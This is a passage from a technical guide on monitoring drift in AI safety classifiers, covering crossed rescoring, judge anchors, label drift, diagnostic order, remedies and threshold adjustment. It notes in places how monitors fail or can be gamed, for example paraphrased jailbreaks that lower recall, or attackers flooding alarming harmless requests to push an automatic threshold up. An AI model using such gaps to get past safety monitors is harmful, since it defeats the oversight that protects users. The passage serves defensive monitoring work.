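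Engineers can partly test the assumption that scores within each class are stable by checking how far above the threshold the extra flags score. With the normally distributed logits assumed earlier, about 785 requests a day score at least 1 above the threshold. If harmful requests doubled, that number would rise to about 1,400. If a slight upward drift in harmless scores caused the same increase in flags, it would rise only to about 830, because most of the extra flags would be just above the threshold. But a new kind of harmless request that scores very high, as fiction did in Leong's test, could look just like an increase in harmful requests.

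### Crossed rescoring

If the gate and the traffic have both changed, engineers can separate their effects by running each version of the gate on each period's traffic. Suppose the example service's flag rate rises from 0.59% to 0.74% in a month that included a gate update. The engineers still have the old gate and a stored sample of the old traffic, so they can measure the flag rate for all four combinations of gate and traffic.

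| | Old traffic | New traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old gate | 0.59% | 0.68% |
| New gate | 0.66% | 0.74% |

The new gate adds 0.07 percentage points on the old traffic and 0.06 on the new, for an average of 0.065. The new traffic adds 0.09 points under the old gate and 0.08 under the new one, for an average of 0.085. The two averages add up to the full increase of 0.15 points. The effects overlap slightly, so without averaging, the split would depend on whether the gate or the traffic was changed first.

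The gate's share can be estimated more precisely than the traffic's share, because both versions of the gate score the same requests. Suppose the engineers rescore 100,000 requests from each period, and on each set the new gate adds about 100 flags and drops about 30. The 95% interval extends about 0.02 points either side of the estimate for the gate's share, and about 0.07 points for the traffic's share. At that width, 100,000 requests would barely be enough to show that the traffic had any effect.

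Three of the four combinations are enough for a rough answer. If the vendor has withdrawn the old gate, the engineers can still run the new gate on the old texts and compare the results with the logged scores. By this comparison, the gate accounts for 0.07 points of the change and the traffic for the remaining 0.08. If privacy rules prevented the operator from keeping the old texts but the old gate still runs, the engineers can run it on the new traffic. The gate then accounts for 0.06 points and the traffic for 0.09.

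The split can also mislead when the gate influences the traffic. When a stricter gate blocks a request, the user may reword it and try again, and rescoring counts the extra attempts as a change in traffic. Gates that read replies have a similar problem if the company replaced the main model during the month. The new model's replies differ even when users ask the same things, and rescoring stored replies counts that difference as a change in traffic.

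Even a reliable estimate of how much a change in traffic raised the flag rate isn't evidence of more harm. An increase of 0.085 points is 850 flags a day. At a recall of 90%, about 940 more harmful requests a day would produce that increase. So would about 14,000 harmless security questions a day, or 1.4% of the service's traffic, if they replaced ordinary requests and the gate flagged 6.7% of them, as Kramár and colleagues' probe did. One large new customer could send that many.

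Reviewers can distinguish these explanations by labelling flagged requests. Running the old gate on the new traffic gives about 6,790 flags a day. About 27% of them would be harmful if harm had doubled, compared with about 13% if the extra traffic were harmless. With 200 labelled flags, the 95% intervals would be about 20% to 33% and 9% to 18%, so reviewers could usually tell within a day which explanation was right. They would still need to audit passed requests to find out whether recall had fallen.

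### What WATCH can diagnose

Some monitoring methods are designed to identify the kind of change automatically. WATCH, which Prinster and colleagues built on conformal martingales, runs two betting tests side by side. One uses only the inputs and checks whether they have moved away from the reference data. The main test also needs the true answers and checks whether the model's errors have become unusual.

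When the input test detects a shift, the main test starts to give more weight to reference items that resemble the current inputs. This lets it adapt to a mild change. Engineers can then read the two results together:

- If only the input test reacts, the inputs have changed but the model is coping (a benign covariate shift).
- If both react, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to help (an extreme covariate shift).
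- If only the main test reacts, the correct answers for similar inputs have probably changed (a concept shift).

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a medical expenditure survey. For each person, their model predicted a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After 500 people, they changed the mix of people, which made the predictions slightly more reliable. An ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted one adapted and didn't. Averages over 200 runs also showed the expected pattern for all three kinds of shift.

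They found similar behaviour on small photographs with artificial changes in brightness. When more than half the images were unaltered and the rest had the mildest change, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. The weighted one raised an alarm only at the most severe level, where 30% of the images were unaltered.

WATCH also detected harmful concept shifts quickly. On the medical survey, it raised the alarm after an average of 116 observations, compared with 537 for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with both methods limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. An ordinary martingale took 115, so the weights didn't account for the speed. The advantage over the sequential test shrank when both methods had only to keep the average time between false alarms above a set minimum. WATCH then ranged from about 1% slower to 26% faster across the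 three datasets.

These results don't transfer easily to a safety gate. The main test needs a true label for every observation it uses, and the experiments changed the whole stream at once. At the example service, a random sample of 116 requests would contain no harmful ones about 89% of the time, so a fall in recall could continue for a long time before it affected the test. Prinster and colleagues used survey data, tables and images, and left foundation models and AI agents to future work.

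Measurement drift can also look like a concept shift, which is a bigger problem. If engineers update the gate, its errors change while the inputs stay the same, so only the main test reacts. The same happens if a new judge starts labelling borderline requests as harmful. An operator who sees only the main test react knows that the relation between requests, scores and labels has changed, but still has to find out which of the three changed.

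The method's main theorem also needed a correction. The first four versions of the paper omitted the condition that each observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap after using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and the fifth version gives a counterexample to the original theorem. The condition holds in the setting they tested, so the experimental results are still valid.

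### Drift in the labels

Audits depend on people or judge models to label requests as harmful, and their standards can change too. In the earlier audit, reviewers found 76 harmful requests among 500 flags. Suppose new guidelines then count some borderline security questions as harmful, which changes the label of one in ten false flags. The reviewers now find about 118 harmful requests in the same 500. Precision appears to rise from 15% to 24%, and the gate seems to catch about 1,400 harmful requests a day instead of 900.

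Small changes in labelling matter most when harm is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that level, wrongly marking one more message in 10,000 would double the reported rate. OpenAI warned that its definitions and tools would keep changing, so later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. Even the clinicians who rated its models' replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

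#### Checking the judge with fixed items

A judge can have its own replay set of items that people have already labelled, which *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) calls anchors. One betting test tracks the judge's quality scores for the product's live replies, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the quality test, or within a set number of items after it, the system attributes the change to the judge.

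Li tested this on ratings of chatbot replies, with 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five live items. Replacing one Gemini model with another made the judge slightly more lenient. The anchor test detected this in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 items. No run wrongly attributed the change to the product, but this was partly guaranteed because the quality test detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

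A stricter judge prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse. With a window of 300 items, the system attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the product in the other 10. But in half of those runs, the product had also got worse. The system reports only a judge change in such cases because the judge's scores are no longer reliable enough to assess the product. An operator who closed the investigation after that report would miss the product's decline.

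With too few anchors, the system can wrongly attribute a change in the judge to the product, which can be worse than detecting the change slowly. In simulations of a judge change with 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, this happened in 48 of 60 runs because the quality test raised its alarm long before the anchor test did. The alternative that Li describes as standard practice, a simple test repeated on a rolling window without correction, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

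Anchors can't detect every kind of judge drift. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for any loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human policy, including when only the cases or the policy have changed. A judge that handles familiar attacks well may misread a new kind while its scores on the old anchors stay the same, so the operator also needs people to label some recent items. Rewriting the judge's prompt to fix the new failures can create errors on cases it used to handle correctly, so the judge needs to score the anchors again after each edit.

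#### Overlap periods

When an operator replaces a judge or its guidelines, the old and new versions should label the same items for a while. Without this overlap, the operator can't tell a change in the labels from a change in the traffic. In the guidelines example, an overlap would show that the same 500 flags give a precision of 15% under the old rules and 24% under the new ones. If precision reached 27% the next month, only the last 3 points would need another explanation.

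A simple conversion from old scores to new ones may not work for individual items. Zhang and Yang compared Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 as judges of research proposals. Gemma 4 was about 0.1 standard deviations stricter on average, but it was 0.8 stricter on weak proposals and 0.4 more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant to the scores couldn't correct both. A straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation between proposals in how much their scores changed.

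Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on known items before it goes into service. Engineers first check whether it still distinguishes good items from bad. If more than half its scores have the same value, or the gap between good and bad items is very small, they shouldn't use it. Next, they check whether the old and new judges rank items more differently than repeated runs of one judge do. If so, they should rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old one. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, they can recalibrate them. The cutoffs come partly from the same experiments, and nobody has tested the procedure on a safety gate.

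Human reviewers need the same check. The operator can mix unmarked items from earlier months into their queue and compare the new labels with the old ones. If reviewers used to label 20% of those items harmful and now label 30% harmful, their standard has changed. Recording which version of the policy each label follows helps the operator tell whether reviewers changed their minds or followed a new rule.

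### Comparing the monitoring methods

The table shows how six causes affect the four kinds of monitoring. Each row assumes that only one thing has changed, though in practice several often change together.

| Cause | Distribution alarms | Calibration snapshots | Audit samples | Service-level objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm of the usual kind | Flag count rises; score tests usually silent | Silent | Precision and misses rise | Harm that gets through worsens |
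| New harmless traffic | Flag count rises; score tests move if samples are large | Silent | Precision falls | False-positive rate worsens |
| Gate update | Usually move quickly | Replay scores move | Precision or misses change | Snapshot age and often replay recall worsen |
| Embedding replacement | Move quickly | Replay scores move and items change order | Errors usually rise | Snapshot age and replay recall worsen |
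| New wording that lowers recall | Usually silent | Silent | Misses rise, but slowly | Harm that gets through worsens slowly; others silent |
| Partial outage | Flag count may dip; score tests usually silent | Silent if replays use a working route | Silent if drawn from the gate's log | Coverage falls on the affected route |

Replay scores change only when the gate or its embeddings have changed. If the scores are steady, precision can show whether harm has increased or new harmless traffic has arrived, since it rises in the first case and falls in the second.

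New wording is the hardest cause to detect because it shows up only in the audit of passed requests. If all the indicators are steady, an operator can rule out most other causes but not new wording.

### An order of checks

The investigator should first check what share of traffic on each route reached the gate and what share received a valid score. These checks take minutes. If some traffic never reached the gate, that is enough to explain a fall in flags, and the other figures describe only the traffic that reached it.

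The investigator next compares the current versions of the gate, embeddings, prompts, policy and threshold with those in the last snapshot, and runs the replay set even if none appears to have changed, in case of a silent update. If the scores have shifted by more than the usual difference between two runs of the same version, crossed rescoring can show how much of the alarm is due to changes in the gate.

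If the alarm came from an audit, the investigator should check the labels before the traffic. The judge can rescore its anchors within an hour, and reviewers can relabel some old items the same day. If the new scores or labels differ from the old ones, that may explain the whole alarm, but it doesn't show that the gate is working, so the investigator should correct the labels and look at the audit again.

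Whatever remains is probably a change in traffic. Breaking the flags down by customer, language, product and score often reveals where it came from. For example, extra flags that come from one new account and score just above the threshold suggest harmless work that the gate flags by mistake, while high scores across many new accounts would be more worrying. These patterns are only clues, so reviewers should test the explanation by labeling a random sample of flags from before and after the change, mixed together so that they can't tell which period each came from.

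The last check is an audit of requests that the gate let through, with extra samples from the accounts and topics that have changed. It is slow, but the investigator should do it even if an earlier check has explained the flags. In the case where prevalence doubled and recall halved, coverage, replay scores, flag counts and precision would all have looked normal while the gate missed 1,000 more harmful requests a day. If the suspected harm is grave, people should start reading passed requests at once, while the quicker checks are still running.

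## Responding to an alarm

Each cause of an alarm needs a different remedy. Lowering the threshold has no effect on requests that never reached the gate, and retraining the gate is wasted work if only the reviewers' standards have changed.

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Requests bypassed the gate or got no valid score | Restore coverage, then score the stored requests that the gate missed | The gate flags known harmful test items on every route |
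| Faulty update to the gate or its embeddings | Roll back to the last good version | Replay scores match the last snapshot |
| Scores moved but kept their order | Set a new threshold | Both error rates return to target |
| Scores no longer match the frequency of harm | Refit the calibration function | Scores near the threshold match observed harm |
| Harmful items no longer outrank harmless ones | Retrain or replace the gate | Recall recovers on new attacks without more false flags |
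| More harm of a familiar kind | Add reviewers and act against the accounts responsible | Reviewers keep up with the flags |
| Reviewers or a judge changed their standard | Correct the labels | Old items get their old labels again |
| Traffic changed but error rates did not | Change nothing and record why | An audit finds both error rates within target |

After restoring coverage, the operator still has to find out what got through in the meantime. Anthropic had to search the 133 million contractor chats that The Next Web reported. A backup gate can shorten such gaps. The delivery company DoorDash screens more than 4 million chat messages a day with its own small classifier, which passes suspicious messages to a language model. Pereira explains in the talk *SafeChat* (2026) that an outside vendor's slower model takes over when DoorDash's servers fail. A backup needs its own threshold because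 its scores are on a different scale.

Rolling back is usually the fastest remedy for a faulty update, but it isn't always possible or safe. A probe has to match the model whose activations it reads, so restoring an old probe may mean restoring the old model too. The vendor may have withdrawn that model, or the model may have a weakness that the update fixed.

When the score scale has shifted, engineers should correct the shift in only one place. After the update that lowered every logit by 0.5, they could add 0.5 back in the calibration function or lower the threshold by 0.5. If two teams each made one of these changes, the example service would stop about 18,900 harmless requests a day instead of 4,995.

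If the traffic has changed but an audit finds the gate's errors within target, the operator can leave the gate alone. The operator should record the evidence, who made the decision and what would reopen it. Without that record, the next engineer who sees the alarm has to repeat the investigation or guess.

### While the cause is unknown

Finding the cause can take days, and the operator may want more protection in the meantime. Lowering the threshold is quick, but it blocks more harmless requests. With the normally distributed logits assumed earlier, lowering it by 0.5 would cut the example service's misses from 100 to about 37 a day and raise false flags from 4,995 to about 18,900. The gate would stop about 220 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught, which may be acceptable if it screens for weapons requests but probably not if it screens for insults.

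The operator could instead hold the additional flags for human review. Reviewing about 14,000 flags a day at one minute each would occupy 29 people on eight-hour shifts. OpenAI recommends a narrower version to developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. The agent should pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and the system should refuse them if no reviewer is available. This is safe, but legitimate work stops when there are too few reviewers.

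Strict settings can also drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards intervened so often. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would improve them over time. By September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

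Exemptions can reduce disruption for legitimate users. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warns that the company's monitors may affect security professionals while it calibrates its classifiers, and describes a programme that gives approved users more permissive access. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that users who lost access to the model GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining this programme. OpenAI also planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on individual requests, so that one suspicious request would no longer affect the customer's other requests.

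Temporary settings can easily outlast the emergency. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before removing content from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that this made Meta less likely to miss violating posts but more likely to remove legitimate ones. The Board overturned Meta's original decisions to remove posts in both cases it examined. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta 'inappropriately removed' Hamas kidnapping videos, oversight board finds* reports that in December Meta had still not restored the old thresholds. An operator can guard against such overruns by setting an expiry date at the start and applying the stricter setting only to the affected topic or route.

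### Testing a new threshold before release

Engineers can first test a new threshold on stored scores. They need to label only the requests that score between the old and new thresholds, because only those would get a different decision.

DoorDash's moderation platform lets a team backtest a new prompt, model or whole sequence of checks on historical data. People mark the results as correct or incorrect, and the platform then calculates error measures that help the team decide whether to release the change. Pereira considers about 1,000 examples a good number, because people who had to label more began to answer carelessly.

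A thousand labels are enough to measure false flags but rarely enough to measure misses. If the example service lowered its threshold by 0.5, about 14,000 requests a day would get a different decision, and about 63 of them would be harmful. A random sample of 1,000 from those 14,000 would contain four or five harmful requests. A random sample of 1,000 from all traffic would contain about one, and the new threshold would change the decision on only about 14 of those 1,000 requests. Recall therefore has to be estimated mainly from the replay set and the audit sample.

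The next step is to run the new setting silently beside the old one. If only the threshold has changed, this takes almost no extra computation, because the system compares the same score with two thresholds. If the model has changed, the system has to score everything twice, once with each model. Pereira's 2025 article, also titled *SafeChat*, describes a two-week test in which DoorDash sent every image to an outside model without acting on the results. Staff reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the others, and found too many false flags to use the model.

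DoorDash then chose a model with more detailed categories, each with its own score and threshold. The new model corrected most of the earlier false flags on a test set that included images the first model had misclassified. This test set favours the new model because it includes the first model's known mistakes but not the new model's own. Reviewing a fresh sample of ordinary images avoids this bias.

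DoorDash first ran its new system on all voice calls without taking automatic action. People reviewed the flagged conversations and adjusted the categories and thresholds until the results were reliable. The system started ending unsafe calls only after that.

A silent test can't show how users will react to being blocked, so the last step is a gradual release, for example to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then everyone. Engineers should assign thresholds by account, because if each request got a random one, a blocked user could retry until the more lenient threshold applied. At 1%, the example service would normally produce about 59 flags a day, so a mistake that raised the flag rate to 2% would be obvious, because it would produce 200. But those accounts would send only about ten harmful requests a day, too few to reveal a fall in recall.

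DoorDash judges the whole system by the number of safety incidents, which doesn't depend on the gate's own scores. Pereira reports that incidents of verbal abuse fell by about half after SafeChat's launch. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

### Adjusting a threshold automatically

Some methods skip these steps and adjust the cutoff after every observation. The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed for models that predict a set or range of answers. The range should contain the true answer a fixed share of the time, such as 90%. The update rule is

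αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

α is the target error rate, and αₜ is the working rate that sets the width of the range at time *t*. The value of errₜ is 1 if the true answer falls outside the range and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how quickly the method reacts. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used, a short run looks like this.

| Observation | True answer | Working rate afterwards |
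|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10.00% |
| 1 | Outside the range | 9.55% |
| 2 | Outside the range | 9.10% |
| 3 | Inside the range | 9.15% |
| 4 | Inside the range | 9.20% |

The two errors lower the working rate, which widens the range and makes the method more conservative. Each error lowers the rate nine times as much as a success raises it, so the rate stays level only if one observation in ten is an error, which is the target.

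However the data change, after *T* observations the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × *T*).

In this example, the limit is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 observations. It applies only to the average, so the method can be too lax for a while and too strict later. With a larger step, the method adapts faster but the range swings more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of 12 stocks' prices. It worked well on all 12, and kept the error rate near 10% even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a method with a fixed rate failed. They displayed the four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, so those four overstate how often it fails.

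An engineer could adapt the rule to hold a gate's false-positive rate at 0.5%. The rule would set the threshold so that a given share of past harmless scores, called the working rate, falls above it. A false flag would lower the working rate and so raise the threshold, while a correct pass would do the reverse. But the paper's step size would be dangerous here, because one false flag would cut the working rate from 0.5% to 0.0025% and a second would push it below zero. The gate would then flag nothing until about 200 more harmless requests had passed. A step of 0.0001 avoids these swings, but the formula then guarantees an average false-positive rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target only after about 10 million harmless requests.

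The rule also needs the true answer after every prediction. A share's volatility is known by the next day, but nobody labels most of a gate's traffic. For false positives, an operator could label only the flags and assume that everything else was harmless, which is true of 99.99% of passed requests at the example service. This shortcut would fail for recall. If the rule received labels only for the harmful requests that the gate caught, it would never record a miss, so it would keep raising the threshold as if the gate were too strict and let more harmful requests through.

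Later versions keep this requirement. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) runs several step sizes together and weights them by past performance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) is designed to react sooner, but the methods it compares still use the true answer at every step.

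### Reweighting old labels

Weighted conformal prediction is meant to adapt without new labels by giving more weight to old labelled items that resemble the new traffic. Leong tested a version of it on the four safety classifiers from his alarm experiments.

For each new text, the method produces a set of plausible labels, which can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. If the set contains both or neither, the system abstains, and a person can decide. The method includes a label when the classifier's uncertainty about it is below a cutoff. The engineer chooses this cutoff so that the sets contain the true label for 90% of the old items, a share called coverage.

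After an alarm, the method trains a logistic regression to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. It uses the regression's output to give each old item a weight between 0.1 and 10, then recalculates the cutoff with those weights.

This failed silently for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and Leong had only a few hundred examples. With so many dimensions, the regression could separate old items from new ones perfectly. It found that no old item resembled the new traffic, so all 300 got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights change almost nothing. The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, even looked healthy:

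(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*² = 30² / 3 = 300,

which is the highest possible value. On paraphrased attacks, Llama Guard's coverage fell by 71.5 points, and reweighting recovered only 1.5 of them. The exception was the main DeBERTa classifier, whose coverage on the same kind of attack rose from 39.5% to 78.5%. On attacks with optimised suffixes, it gained only 2 points.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. On real jailbreaks from public collections, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's 69% was its coverage without any reweighting. Reweighting the full embeddings added 7.5 points, and reducing them added about 13 more. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong measured these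 gains on only one kind of shift.

The results are hard to interpret because all the calibration items were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful. The test therefore changed the mix of labels as well as the texts, while weighted conformal prediction assumes that only the texts change. Leong also used approximate weights and a simplified formula, so the method's mathematical guarantee doesn't apply and the gains are only empirical results for this implementation.

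He didn't measure how often the system abstained either. A set that contains both labels always includes the true one, so a method could reach 100% coverage by sending every request to a person. Raising the cutoff can only add labels to a set, so some of the measured gains may come from sending more requests to reviewers. An operator who tries the method should check the individual weights and the abstention rate before trusting the coverage.

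### Should thresholds move at all?

A fixed threshold makes decisions easier to audit and explain. If the log contains the score, an auditor can reproduce the decision, and similar requests get the same treatment in March and October. Slow changes in traffic can't move the threshold. However, these advantages depend on the scoring model staying fixed too. Perspective's updates, for example, nearly halved the number of prompts that a constant threshold of 0.5 would have flagged.

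People who favour moving thresholds argue that a threshold's exact value matters less than the protection it provides. Pereira recommends asking language models for scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, partly so that a team can move the threshold if it turns out to be too high or too low.

But a threshold that moves to keep one error rate constant can make the other much worse. Suppose the novelists' fiction from the earlier example more than doubles the false-positive rate, and the fiction's logits vary as much as those of other harmless requests. An automatic rule would raise the threshold by about 0.54 to bring the false-positive rate back to 0.5%. Recall would then fall from 90% to 77%, and misses would more than double to about 230 a day. Attackers could cause the same change by sending about 10,000 harmless requests that look alarming each day from many accounts.

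One compromise is to keep the error targets fixed and let people change the threshold through reviewed, numbered versions. The record for each version would include the old and new values, the reason for the change, the test results for both kinds of error, who approved it and how to reverse it. If the log also stores the version number with every decision, auditors can still reproduce old decisions. Anthropic published part of such a record for its August 2026 biology update, including the measured effect and examples of affected questions, such as interpreting lab results.

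This seems the best default if false flags and misses have separate targets. In the fiction example, reviewers would see that no threshold could restore the false-positive rate without lowering recall. They could then retrain the gate or give the novelists' product its own threshold. A rule with a single target would have allowed the extra misses without alerting anyone.

The main drawback is delay. After the update that lowered every logit by 0.5, the gate misses 117 more harmful requests a day, so about 350 more would get through during a three-day review. To limit this, the owner can let the engineer on duty lower the threshold immediately within an agreed range, with a review afterwards, but require approval before anyone raises it. Leong similarly recommends that alarms from harmless drift prompt an investigation rather than automatic enforcement.

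### How responses go wrong

#### Labels only for flagged items

When people label only what the gate flags, the data used to improve the gate leaves out its misses. DoorDash's small classifier labeled abusive abbreviations as safe, so it never passed them to the language model behind it, which might have recognized them as abusive. The company learned about the problem from incidents that reached its safety staff. Pereira then had to collect enough abusive messages with abbreviations to retrain the classifier.

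Complaints are also a biased source of labels. DoorDash's first harmful examples came from reported incidents, and people rarely report mildly offensive messages. The classifier trained on these examples gave mostly scores near one extreme or the other. A second round of training added messages graded by a slower moderation service, and the scores became more gradual.

Retraining can make the problem worse. Pereira's *After It Works* describes using the language model's judgements to train the cheap classifier, which lowers costs over time. But if the language model receives only messages that the classifier flagged as suspicious, it can't correct the classifier's misses. Sending it a random 1 in 1,000 of the cleared messages would help, and would add about 4,000 calls a day for DoorDash. At the example service, a team that labelled all passed requests as harmless for retraining would mislabel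 about 3,000 attacks a month and train the gate to keep missing them.

These missing labels also bias decisions about the threshold. If a team labels every flagged request, it can calculate exactly what raising the threshold would do, because the change would affect only labeled requests. Lowering the threshold would affect requests that passed without review, so the team can't calculate the result. A team that changes the threshold only when it has evidence will therefore tend to raise it.

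#### A reference that absorbs the drift

Resetting the reference stops a distribution alarm whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. Suppose engineers collect a new reference the week after the update that lowered every logit by 0.5. The alarm stops because new scores are now compared with the shifted ones, but the gate still misses more than twice as many harmful requests as before the update. A rolling reference resets automatically in the same way. Engineers should replace a reference only after a labelled audit finds both error rates within target.

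#### Thresholds raised to quiet alarms

A team with too many flags to review can bring the number back to normal by raising the gate's threshold, but the gate will then miss more harmful requests. If harmful requests double, the example service's flags rise from 5,895 to 6,790 a day. Raising the threshold by about 0.07 would bring flags back to 5,895, but misses would rise from 200 to about 224, and the team could no longer tell from the flag count that harmful requests had doubled.

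Raising the alarm's own limit can hide a problem in the same way. Leong's recalibration on mixed traffic removed most of the false alarms, so a higher limit is sometimes right. But engineers should first label the traffic behind the alarms to check that it is harmless, then confirm that the new limit still detects known failures, such as an old faulty update replayed through the monitor. It also helps if the people who have to clear the queue of flags can't change either threshold on their own.
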